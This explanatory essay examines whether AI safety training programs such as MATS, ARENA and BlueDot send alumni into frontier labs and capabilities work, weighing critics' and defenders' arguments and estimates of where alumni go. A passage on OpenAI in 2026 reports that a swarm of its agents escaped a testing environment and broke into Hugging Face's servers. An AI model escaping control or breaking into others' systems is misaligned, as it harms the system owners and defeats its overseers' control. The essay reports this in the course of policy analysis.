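# Do AI safety training programs supply frontier labs and capabilities work?

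## How training programs lead into AI safety jobs

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers didn't intend. Universities have been slow to teach it, so since about 2021 a group of organisations has built a separate route into the field, which runs from an introductory course to a bootcamp, a mentored fellowship and then a job. The job may be at a nonprofit, a government institute, a university or a frontier lab. Frontier labs, called "scaling labs" in older writing, are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The jobs at these labs are disputed because critics say that programs meant to make AI safer are supplying trained people to the companies making it more powerful.

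### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

BlueDot Impact is a common first training program. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs free online courses, which over 10,000 people have taken, according to BlueDot's *About us*. Most start with a general course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) and then specialise, for instance in technical safety. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot advertises that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it also teaches biosecurity, so some of those roles may be unrelated to AI safety.

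A bootcamp is a short, intensive course in the engineering skills that safety research uses. The best known, ARENA, runs for five weeks in London. In the edition of May and June 2026, participants spent an optional first week on neural networks, then a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). They spent the last week on a project of their own. Of 571 applicants, 26 finished the course, during which they built GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. An employer who wanted to make models more powerful would value the same skills. ARENA therefore selects first for how likely someone is to pursue safety over general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both".

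Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, ran earlier bootcamps, the general MLAB and the interpretability-focused REMIX. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, describes two careers that suggest where the bootcamps could lead. Max Nadeau planned to visit the San Francisco Bay Area for three days, but someone he met there offered him a job teaching at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks, interned at Redwood and later became a grantmaker. Gabriel Wu did REMIX as a Harvard student, ran the university's AI safety group, worked with a research nonprofit and eventually joined OpenAI, where he works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

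The next step after a bootcamp is a fellowship, a funded placement of some months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. There are now many fellowships, and the main ones include MATS, SPAR, Pivotal, ERA and LASR Labs. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes LASR Labs as a 13-week program in London where small teams each take one project through to publication, and ERA as a ten-week program in Cambridge on safety and governance. On the policy side, GovAI took 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025.

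People do not take these programs in a strict order. ARENA lists MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among the places its alumni go next, but eight of the 26 people on its mid-2026 course had already come from AI safety work or a fellowship. Some people do two fellowships. Naci Cankaya, for example, worked with one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, and now works on verifying AI agreements at MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

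### MATS, step by step

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the largest of the fellowships and the one with the most published detail. It has offices in Berkeley and London and began in late 2021 with a pilot of about five people, including Ryan Kidd, who now helps run it. In January 2026, Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that 446 fellows had gone through the program. The count on MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, has since reached 631. Part of the increase may come from counting different groups of people, because Kidd's number left out those who had only taken associated training courses, and MATS (2026) gave a figure of "over 500 researchers" that same month. But the program has also grown, going from two cohorts a year to three in 2026, with 120 places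 planned for that summer alone.

Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form, which includes two long answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Those who want to do hands-on machine learning research then take one or two standard assessments of their research taste and technical skill; the coding test takes three to five hours. All applicants then choose "streams", which are research agendas that each have one or more mentors. The mentors read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

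Mentors do much of the choosing. Kidd described selection as something like a service to them, and some set their own tests. For example, applicants to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, spend about ten hours investigating a problem and then present what they found.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A first screen by a language model removed about a tenth of them, and scoring against set criteria cut the rest to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 got offers, or 5.7% of everyone who applied. Kidd had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 7% for people who got as far as applying to particular streams, and at 4 or 5% for everyone who filled in the first form. By the second measure, MATS became slightly easier to get into as it grew.

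When scoring applicants for hands-on research, MATS gave half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Applicants described their motivation in the first form, but it had no separate weight in the score. If anyone looked more closely at why applicants wanted the training, it was probably the mentors. The intake leans heavily towards people who can run machine learning experiments. Applicants could tick several tracks, and 107 of the 126 who got offers had ticked the empirical one.

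The research phase normally lasts 12 weeks. The fellow and mentor settle on a project in the first few weeks, and the fellow later writes a research plan and presents a poster at a closing symposium. They meet for at least an hour a week, and a research manager employed by MATS helps when a project stalls. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

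Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. In January 2026, about three quarters of fellows were going on to the extension, and in recent cohorts MATS has accepted roughly 80% of applicants. Fellows do much of their publishable work during the extension, and mentors can observe them for most of a year.

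Fellows hope to leave with a paper and a reference. Kidd said people need both to get hired, but employers seem to care more about the reference. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, the strongest signal was having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. This is because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so a bad hire takes up scarce supervision. Praise from an unknown professor carries little weight because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Some organisations suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would mean giving up most of the research.

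In a 2025 survey by MATS, alumni most often named better research or technical skill as a benefit (32 mentions). They also named a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and the mentor's reference (21). The survey was opt-in and drew mostly engaged alumni, so it is a poor guide to how much MATS helps the average fellow. But it suggests that much of the help comes from being vouched for, which gives mentors a lot of influence over who gets hired and possibly where.

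### Who pays for the training

Philanthropists provide most of the funding for AI safety training programs. The most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Funders use "capacity-building" to mean bringing more people into a field, and the sum covers much besides training. The team supports MATS and BlueDot, as well as student groups, workshops and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. MATS also credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy with keeping its programs going.

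The argument for spending the money this way is that someone who takes a little time out of an AI safety career to bring in an equally talented friend contributes almost two careers instead of one. This works only if outside efforts change people's career choices, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* offers survey evidence that they do. In 2023, 60% of respondents, most of whom worked on catastrophic risks or looked likely to, named a program or organisation that the team was funding among the top four influences on their careers. The team ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations that do capacity-building, a bias that the essay acknowledges. Only 2% named MATS, compared with 25% who named university groups, but the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small.

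That premise matters to the critics as much as to the funders, because programs that change careers deserve some of the credit or blame for where those careers lead. If the programs mostly certify people who would have got there anyway, they do less good, and any harm they do is smaller too. Either way, a lab that hires a MATS fellow gets a researcher whom somebody else's money has helped to train and test, although some labs contribute their employees' time as mentors.

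### Why alumni go to frontier labs

Pay is the obvious reason to choose a frontier lab over a nonprofit. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that frontier labs pay safety staff the same rates as anyone else, and that a junior software engineer might start at around $350,000 a year. He guessed, without inside data, that people from mid-level up make over a million. By his account, FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was paying research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000. The gap is smaller at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, which he believed offered upwards of $300,000 for most roles. But nonprofits can't offer shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company.

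Computing power and access to models also draw people to the labs, though less strongly than one might expect. Most MATS fellows spent far less than the $12,000 computing budget they had in early 2026, and Kidd thought that plenty of interpretability research could be done on freely available models, since these are about as capable as the best models of a year or so before. Other research, such as studying whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, needs the strongest systems. Some safety work exists only inside the labs. People in what MATS calls implementation roles build safety measures into products that millions use, and nobody can learn that job from outside. But labs tend to fill these roles with their own engineers, so a fellow from outside has a better chance of getting a research role.

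Fast-growing safety teams also create vacancies. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year as of January 2026, and FAR.AI was doubling. He had heard that one person on the Anthropic team had 18 people reporting to them. Managers with that many reports want recruits who can work without much supervision, and a year at MATS is supposed to produce them.

### What alumni do there, and three complaints

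Frontier labs employ people in both safety and capabilities work. A safety team is a group inside a lab whose stated job is to reduce the risks of the lab's models. For example, Johannes Treutlein, a MATS fellow in 2022, has worked since 2024 on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, looking for ways the company's safety methods could fail. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more useful, such as rewriting the training code so that the next model learns more from the same chips.

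Many jobs fall between safety and capabilities work. Capabilities-adjacent work is done in the name of safety, or close to it, but also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. One example is tuning a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Researchers developed the method largely to steer models, but it also helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that customers would pay for.

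Kidd goes further and says that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compares it to making a plane land reliably where its passengers want to go, which gives people a reason to build a faster engine. His claim is more useful as a warning that safety and capabilities work differ by degree, because taken literally it would count every job in the field as both and leave nothing to argue about. Treutlein's work, for example, may make Anthropic's models a little easier to sell, but that is not its main effect.

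Critics of the training programs make three complaints, which call for different evidence. One is that alumni end up doing capabilities work. Checking this requires knowing what work alumni do. A list of their employers is not enough, because someone who stress-tests models and an engineer who speeds up training would both appear under "Anthropic".

Mentors from the labs may also steer good people towards their own employers. MATS's *Autumn 2026* tells applicants that fellows with one group of Anthropic mentors often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Such steering could be a problem even if every recruit joined a safety team, because nonprofits and governments would lose people they need.

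The remaining complaint is that the programs, by working so closely with the labs, make the labs look more responsible than they are. People call this safety-washing, and they disagree about whether it has to be deliberate. It would be possible even if no fellow took a job at a lab, because a company can improve its reputation just by having its researchers listed as mentors.

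## Does supplying frontier labs with safety researchers do harm or good?

Some critics believe that safety teams at frontier labs do more harm than good. If they are right, a training program could do harm through the safety teams its alumni join, even if none of them go into capabilities work. The critics' argument is mostly about the labs, but it also applies to the programs that help staff them.

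### The critics' case

Remmelt Ellen (2024) gave four reasons in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. First, Ellen argued that the work can't succeed, because safety researchers look for general ways to contain AI systems while engineers at the same labs make those systems more complex and connect them to more of the world. Second, safety research also helps capabilities work. Methods for inspecting and steering a model help turn it into a product, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Third, labs are under competitive pressure, which had led OpenAI to partner with Microsoft and had led Anthropic to promise investors a model ten times more capable. A company under such pressure can tell its safety staff to do work they never signed up for. Ellen had heard third-hand that this was happening at Google DeepMind,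 but could not confirm it. Fourth, safety work improves a lab's reputation.

The first of these reasons applies to safety research anywhere. If nobody can contain advanced AI, safety research is futile at a nonprofit too, and it hardly matters where the programs send people. Competitive pressure is a more specific complaint about the labs.

Joe Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, gives a different account of that pressure in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, from June 2025. He thinks most of the safety work that labs choose to do either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to, and makes little progress on the hard problem of controlling systems smarter than people. He sees this as the danger, rather than managers forcing safety researchers onto capabilities work. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important research, but he doubts that one more researcher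 would add much to it, and he expects the lab to use whatever it can for capabilities.

One reader illustrated that trade-off with hypothetical numbers. In the example, nonprofit researchers would solve alignment with 80% probability if they had enough time, and a lab would do so with 20% probability. If either success would be enough and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. A new recruit who raises the lab's chance by 0.01 percentage points lowers the chance of joint failure by 0.002 points. But if the recruit also speeds up AI, and the lost time lowers the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points, the gain is cancelled. The result depends heavily on who is more likely to succeed. If the two probabilities were swapped, the nonprofits' chance would have to fall by more than 0.04 points, sixteen times as much, before the recruit did net harm. Nobody knows the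 real figures, but the example shows why people who think the labs are unlikely to succeed believe that even slight acceleration outweighs a recruit's contribution.

Rogero advises people to work on policy or join an organisation such as METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Training programs also send people into these jobs, so his argument against working at frontier labs counts against the programs only to the extent that they steer people towards those labs.

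Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, proposed a test that applies to these programs in the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He asked whether a program mostly sends people to places where the incentives point towards building more powerful AI, or towards becoming more powerful themselves. He prefers programs that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. He called this the best short version of a judgement he couldn't reduce to a sentence, though he was confident enough in the judgement to register predictions.

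The test doesn't depend on job titles. An alignment researcher with Anthropic shares would probably fail it, however sincere their motives, while an evaluator at an independent nonprofit would probably pass. MATS supplies both, so its result would be mixed. The test can't show how much incentives influence people, and Habryka gave no evidence on that.

### The defenders' case

Ryan Kidd of MATS answered this kind of criticism in 2024 by listing five beliefs. He thought it was generally good to help researchers get hired onto lab safety teams. He wanted the people on those teams to have more research experience and care more about reducing risk, and believed MATS improved its fellows in both respects. He also wanted the teams to be larger, and expected a stronger pool of applicants to lead to more hires. He valued letting senior safety researchers hire people whose work they had observed for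 up to six and a half months. Finally, if an alumnus defected to pure capabilities work, he would still rather it were someone who cared about the risks, though he accepted that this had to be weighed against the research skills MATS had given them.

The answer depends a good deal on whether better applicants lead labs to build larger safety teams. If a lab has a fixed number of safety posts, a MATS fellow who gets one displaces another candidate, and the benefit is only the difference between the two. If the lab would hire more people whenever it found good ones, each fellow adds to the team. Anthropic's alignment team was growing quickly in early 2026, which fits the second case better, but a lab less interested in safety work might fit the first.

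Kidd cited mentors' ratings from the winter of 2023–24 as evidence of his fellows' motives. On a scale of ten, where five meant someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient, the median fellow scored eight, and 85% scored six or more. A critic objected that many of those mentors worked at frontier labs or closely with them, and so had taken the path in dispute. Kidd replied that lab mentors had given lower ratings, averaging 7.3 against 8.0 from the rest, though he allowed that their fellows may have been less committed. Either way, a single rating can't show that MATS made anyone care more, or that they will still care after three years at a lab. Kidd also worried about "value drift" and was planning a workshop on safety culture in labs.

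A Google DeepMind employee, who admitted to being biased, said in the same discussion that it was "extremely important" for whoever builds AGI to have a world-class alignment team, but that sending people to capabilities teams would be bad. The employee also argued that the labs were a natural next step for most fellows. About 44% had worked on interpretability, where the labs had some of the best teams, and another 17% on overseeing or controlling models, which can require a lot of computing power and the newest systems. Government institutes and METR mostly did evaluations, and only 18% of fellows worked on those or on demonstrations of risk. The critic they were both answering replied that MATS strongly influences what fellows want to do, because it chooses both the mentors and the fellows, and that it had picked too much interpretability and too little governance. That seems a fair point,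 since a program can't defend where its alumni go by citing interests it selected for.

Another argument accepts that some alumni go into capabilities research but holds that safety research is so neglected that the programs still help. In the comments on the capacity-building essay, one reader gave the example of a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 of each, the ratio would fall from ten to one to seven to one, which the reader considered an improvement even though half the alumni went into capabilities research. A commenter from MATS went further and guessed that one extra safety researcher might offset about a hundred extra capabilities researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers among the program's alumni is far below that. But the ratio may be the wrong thing to measure. In the example, capabilities research also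 gains 5% more people, and if safety depends on having enough years to finish the work, that growth could matter more than the improved ratio.

### What Carlsmith conceded

Joe Carlsmith's account of why he joined Anthropic is unusually informative because he agrees with the critics about so much. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, writing about the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he was joining the company to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave.

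He thought the job suited his skills and would give him a closer view of how a lab makes decisions. He took seriously the objection that better instructions wouldn't address most of the danger, since a model trying to seize power would be disobeying its instructions anyway. But he saw some risk of catastrophe even from obedient models, and expected the instructions to matter in ways he couldn't yet foresee.

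Carlsmith judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He didn't think his decision to join depended on it, because a person can do good inside an institution that does harm. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He also accepted that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and that by joining he would make this worse.

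In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone shaping the model's character should hold shares that would lose value if he found it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, but to keep the question open. Another Anthropic employee said they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for costly safety measures. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

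Carlsmith's reasoning doesn't transfer easily to someone finishing a fellowship. He had published his views at length before he joined, so outsiders can tell if they shift, and he agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. A new researcher has no such record and much less bargaining power. 80,000 Hours also writes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It revised its career advice in May 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about the labs.

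### RLHF and the problem of dual use

The critics' best example of safety work turning into capabilities work is RLHF, the training method that helped make chatbots worth paying for. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that all safety work is capabilities work, and that he was "50-50" on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. He could imagine doing safety research without advancing capabilities only in a sealed lab that had enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff and kept everything secret until the end.

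He gave three reasons for thinking the harm might be small. Others would soon have found the idea if Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and their colleagues had not. A delay of a year or two would have helped little, because so few people were working on safety at the time. And the stronger models that followed made new safety research possible, such as experiments in which models debate each other, which required models that could argue well enough.

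The first reason is a weaker defence of the field than it looks. If someone else would have invented RLHF anyway, its inventors did little harm but also little good, and the same reasoning applies to whatever today's fellows discover. The claim about delay assumes that interest in safety would not have grown until a product like ChatGPT appeared, but some came earlier, since MATS started about a year before ChatGPT's release. Still, Kidd recalls those early cohorts as rather directionless and thinks public exposure to AI contributed a lot to the field's growth. We can only guess how much sooner RLHF brought powerful AI and whether anyone would have used the extra time well.

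Critics see the same pattern in newer research. Rogero mentions scalable oversight, in which people use AI systems to help supervise systems more capable than themselves. It requires building AIs that match or surpass human researchers before anyone knows how to align them. Engineers can even treat a test for dangerous abilities as a score to raise. Yet Rogero has also written, in reply to a reader, that he supports many kinds of alignment work and expects many of them to advance capabilities "very little or not at all". The head of the largest fellowship, by contrast, doubts that harmless safety research exists.

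If Rogero is right, MATS could reduce the harm a good deal by choosing mentors whose research has little commercial use. If Kidd is right, the most MATS can do is look for work whose safety benefit is large compared with its boost to capabilities. Either way, the choice of topic matters at least as much as the choice of employer, because a lab can read and apply whatever a nonprofit publishes, and working inside the lab mainly gets findings into products sooner.

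### Did the safety movement create the labs?

Another commenter under the capacity-building essay argued more broadly that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks. If so, the commenter argued, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. The commenter wasn't certain that the labs should count as results of those efforts.

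Habryka found the conclusion "pretty plausible" but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for everything the labs have done must also credit it with everything else that followed from it. In his view, this includes a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which people now draw on when they try to work out what to do. He thought the value of this record might outweigh the harm done by the acceleration.

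Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote the essay, gave similar reasons but defended the movement more firmly. Without it, she thinks, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. She doesn't believe the labs arrived so much earlier that society lost much useful time. She also argues that so much money and talent now flows into AI for other reasons that today's programs can speed it up only a little. Bergal helps fund such programs, so she is defending her own work, although her essay acknowledges that this work can do harm.

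Her point about today's programs is the more persuasive part of her argument. One more employee at a company that already has thousands usually can't redirect an industry the way founding a lab can. Today's programs also can't have caused the events in the charge, because DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in early 2021, and MATS ran its pilot at the end of that year. The history does show that people who set out to make AI safe have, more than once, ended up leading the race to build it. That is a stronger reason to worry about what ambitious alumni might found than about which safety team they join.

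### What safety staff can change from inside

Many defenders hope that safety-minded employees will change how a lab behaves. One reader of Ellen's post argued that if careful people turn down these jobs, the labs will hire people who care less, and the whole organisation's beliefs will drift in that direction. The reader even favoured taking capabilities jobs, because colleagues can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who talks about extinction but might listen to a worried engineer.

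Ellen replied that people should not decide individually whether to take lab jobs. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending those jobs, a whole community would be withdrawing its approval, which could have more effect than a few sympathetic employees. Rogero challenges the argument "better me than someone else", which holds only if the new employee is no better than the alternative hire at advancing capabilities and noticeably better at improving safety. The first condition is a problem for selective training programs, because the more they raise a person's research skill, the less likely it is to hold.

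Rogero is also sceptical of leaving people inside labs to raise the alarm, because labs share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. A whistleblower can usually act only once, and no single moment may look alarming enough to outsiders to justify speaking out.

Both sides can cite events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 as evidence. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Around the start of October it fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang.

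According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but would not give specific reasons.

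In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that none of them had knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still making up its rules for the METR investigation as it went along. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni, who had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors, said board members knew about the talks and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI's complaint against her concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking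 a story about OpenAI's newest models to the press.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. The company may have evidence that it can't publish, and the three have an obvious interest in how the story looks. But the letter also describes what they were able to do before they lost their jobs. Wang helped run the program that sets out arguments for why a model is safe, and coined the term "pacing", which became the theme of a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Korbak co-wrote the company's safety strategy. In September Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly promised to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. This is more influence than one would expect from Rogero's argument.

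However, the company could end that influence in an afternoon. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. Korbak and colleagues feared that those who remained would be afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts, since they could no longer tell what was allowed. If they are right, the damage goes well beyond the loss of three jobs, because researchers who are alarmed but keep quiet do the public little more good than if they had never worked there.

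All three had worked on AI safety elsewhere before OpenAI hired them: Korbak at Anthropic, Balesni at Apollo Research and Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute. Balesni and Wang had therefore left the sort of independent organisation that critics want people to join. In their letter after the firings, the three urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission and did not call on them to leave.

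## Where alumni of the programs work

The programs' effect depends on how many alumni join the labs and what they do there, regardless of who is right about lab safety teams. Published estimates of the share of alumni doing capabilities work range from 1.4% to about 11%. Most of these estimates come from MATS, and no program appears to have published a count of its alumni by lab and role.

### What MATS found in 2024

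In early to mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs, which ran from late 2021 to the summer of 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two of them (46%) answered. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it has the wrong aims), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so MATS reports a total of 78% in alignment work. Only 1.4% said they were working on AI capabilities.

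With 72 respondents, 1.4% is one person. MATS first published a figure of 7%, or five people, but corrected it because two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered and another two had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding those two late answers would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who answered late. The objection is fair, but the percentage is a very rough guide because two late replies could almost triple it.

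MATS also published how the three remaining people described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and one worked on startups meant to improve AI safety. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model gains most of its knowledge and ability, so work on it is central to capabilities work. The startup job hardly sounds like capabilities work.

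A bigger problem is that about 85 alumni did not answer the survey. Those who moved to capabilities teams may not have wanted to answer a survey from a safety program. If a tenth of the alumni who did not answer were doing capabilities work, the share among all alumni would have been about 6%.

Ryan Kidd said in the same year that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on capabilities. He did not say how many people that was, but it could be two out of 54 or three out of 81. He was probably using an earlier set of answers, in which case the difference between his figure and the 1.4% is one or two people. He added that one alumnus had joined a capabilities team at a lab and moved to safety projects there as soon as they could.

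In 2024, many more fellows wanted lab jobs than got them. MATS followed up on the 36 people who took its extension between April and July of that year, though only 16 answered a survey at the end and 18 answered questions about five months later. Most had aimed for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a technical job outside safety, and three of the 18 had no job. Anthropic's alignment team has grown a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to what fellows can expect now.

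### Newer counts

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, so the results don't depend on who answers a survey. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged who was working in AI safety. In response to a reader's question, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay made this estimate quickly, by eye and without a formal definition.

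The 4.5% is not quite an estimate of capabilities work. Labs also employ lawyers, security engineers and policy staff, and job titles often don't show what a person does. One alumnus told MATS in the 2024 survey they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", on a team that studies models deliberately given dangerous traits. Someone who saw only the title could not tell that job from one in pretraining. On the other hand, Clay's estimate leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

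The share also averages over very different programs. Talos prepares people for policy work and Tarbell for journalism, while most MATS fellows do machine learning research, so the share is probably higher at MATS. Even if all 30 people had come through MATS, they would make up 14% of its 218 fellows in the dataset.

MATS's recent figures are higher than its 2024 survey would suggest. When it invited applications for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Another version of the announcement limited the claim to people who graduated before 2025, which is sensible because more recent fellows may still have been on the extension. MATS did not explain its method or say how many alumni it had traced.

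A commenter from MATS said in the discussion of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building essay that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. That means about 11% of the alumni in these two kinds of role do capabilities work. If the ratio and the 80% describe the same group, about 10% of all alumni do capabilities work, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. This is the highest published estimate, and it is more believable because MATS would presumably prefer a lower one.

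It is unclear whether the share really rose that much. Labs may have hired more alumni, or MATS may have traced people who had ignored its survey. MATS may also have classified jobs more strictly than alumni had classified their own.

### What the other programs publish

ARENA surveyed the 29 participants in its January–February 2026 course before it started and again on the last day. By the last day, four were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. These answers are good evidence of what participants wanted, but the survey was too early to show where they went to work.

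BlueDot doesn't define the "impactful roles" it advertises or break them down by employer. But it tells prospective students that hiring managers at "all the major AI companies" recruit from its community, so it treats access to the labs as a selling point.

Other programs name employers but don't say how many alumni went to each, so their lists show only that some alumni reach the labs. GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as places its alumni went in 2025. Pivotal, which has 129 alumni, also lists DeepMind and the UK institute, along with several nonprofits and Anthropic's fellowship. LASR Labs does not appear to have published any breakdown.

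Adding the programs' results together would also give an unreliable total. Clay found that 72 of the 647 fellows (11%) went on to another fellowship. Both programs could count such a person as a success, and the first might do so before the person had found a job.

### Why the figures disagree

The estimates differ in whom they cover, who classified the jobs and what happened to people on lab safety teams.

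| Estimate of capabilities work | People it covers | Who classified the jobs | Lab safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (MATS, 2024) | 72 alumni who answered a survey | The alumni | Mostly counted as alignment |
| 3.7% (Kidd, 2024) | Surveyed alumni, number not given | The alumni | Not stated |
| 4.5% (Clay) | 647 fellows from nine programs | Clay | Left out if clearly on a safety team |
| About 11% (MATS, 2026) | Alumni in safety or capabilities roles | MATS, by an unpublished method | Not stated |

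The last column matters most to critics of the labs. A reader asked MATS in 2024 whether its alignment category included safety jobs at labs. Kidd replied that people in those jobs had generally chosen that category, and that some had also chosen capabilities. He said MATS was researching where each alumnus worked and would publish the results separately. The 8:1 ratio may come from that research, but it doesn't separate a safety job at OpenAI from one at a nonprofit. Someone who agrees with Remmelt Ellen that lab safety teams do net harm would want to count part of the 78% with capabilities work, but can't tell how much.

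Even a full list of alumni and their teams would leave some jobs hard to classify. Pretraining is capabilities work, and looking for ways a lab's safety methods could fail is safety work, but building safety measures into a product could count as either. Hiring managers told MATS that engineers who do this have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. An engineer who does this well makes the model both safer and easier to sell. MATS would probably call that a safety job, while a strict critic would call it capabilities-adjacent.

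One reader of the capacity-building essay wanted to count some alignment research as capabilities work too. On this view, research that makes today's models reliable but won't work on much stronger ones mainly helps labs continue developing AI. The distinction makes sense in principle, but nobody can yet use it to classify jobs because nobody knows which methods will work on much stronger models.

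Classification can also be inconsistent within one organisation. In MATS's analysis of a survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025, a table shows 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort working at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives the share as "50–80%+". The two ranges presumably use different definitions. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

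All these figures are also snapshots, and people change jobs. In September 2026 Joe Benton and Josh Engels left frontier labs for METR. Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had earlier moved from independent organisations to OpenAI. Clay says the dataset could help show what share of alumni are still in AI safety after one, two or three years.

### How many safety jobs would have to be mislabelled

The 8:1 ratio can be used to calculate how wrong the "safety" label would have to be for MATS's alumni to do more harm than good. Everything in the author's calculation except the ratio is an assumption.

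Suppose eight of nine alumni have jobs labelled safety and one works in capabilities. Suppose also that a real safety job does one unit of good, and a job that advances capabilities does one unit of harm, whatever its label. If a share *x* of the eight safety jobs really advance capabilities, the good is 8(1 − *x*) and the harm is 1 + 8*x*. The harm exceeds the good when *x* is above 7/16, or about 44%.

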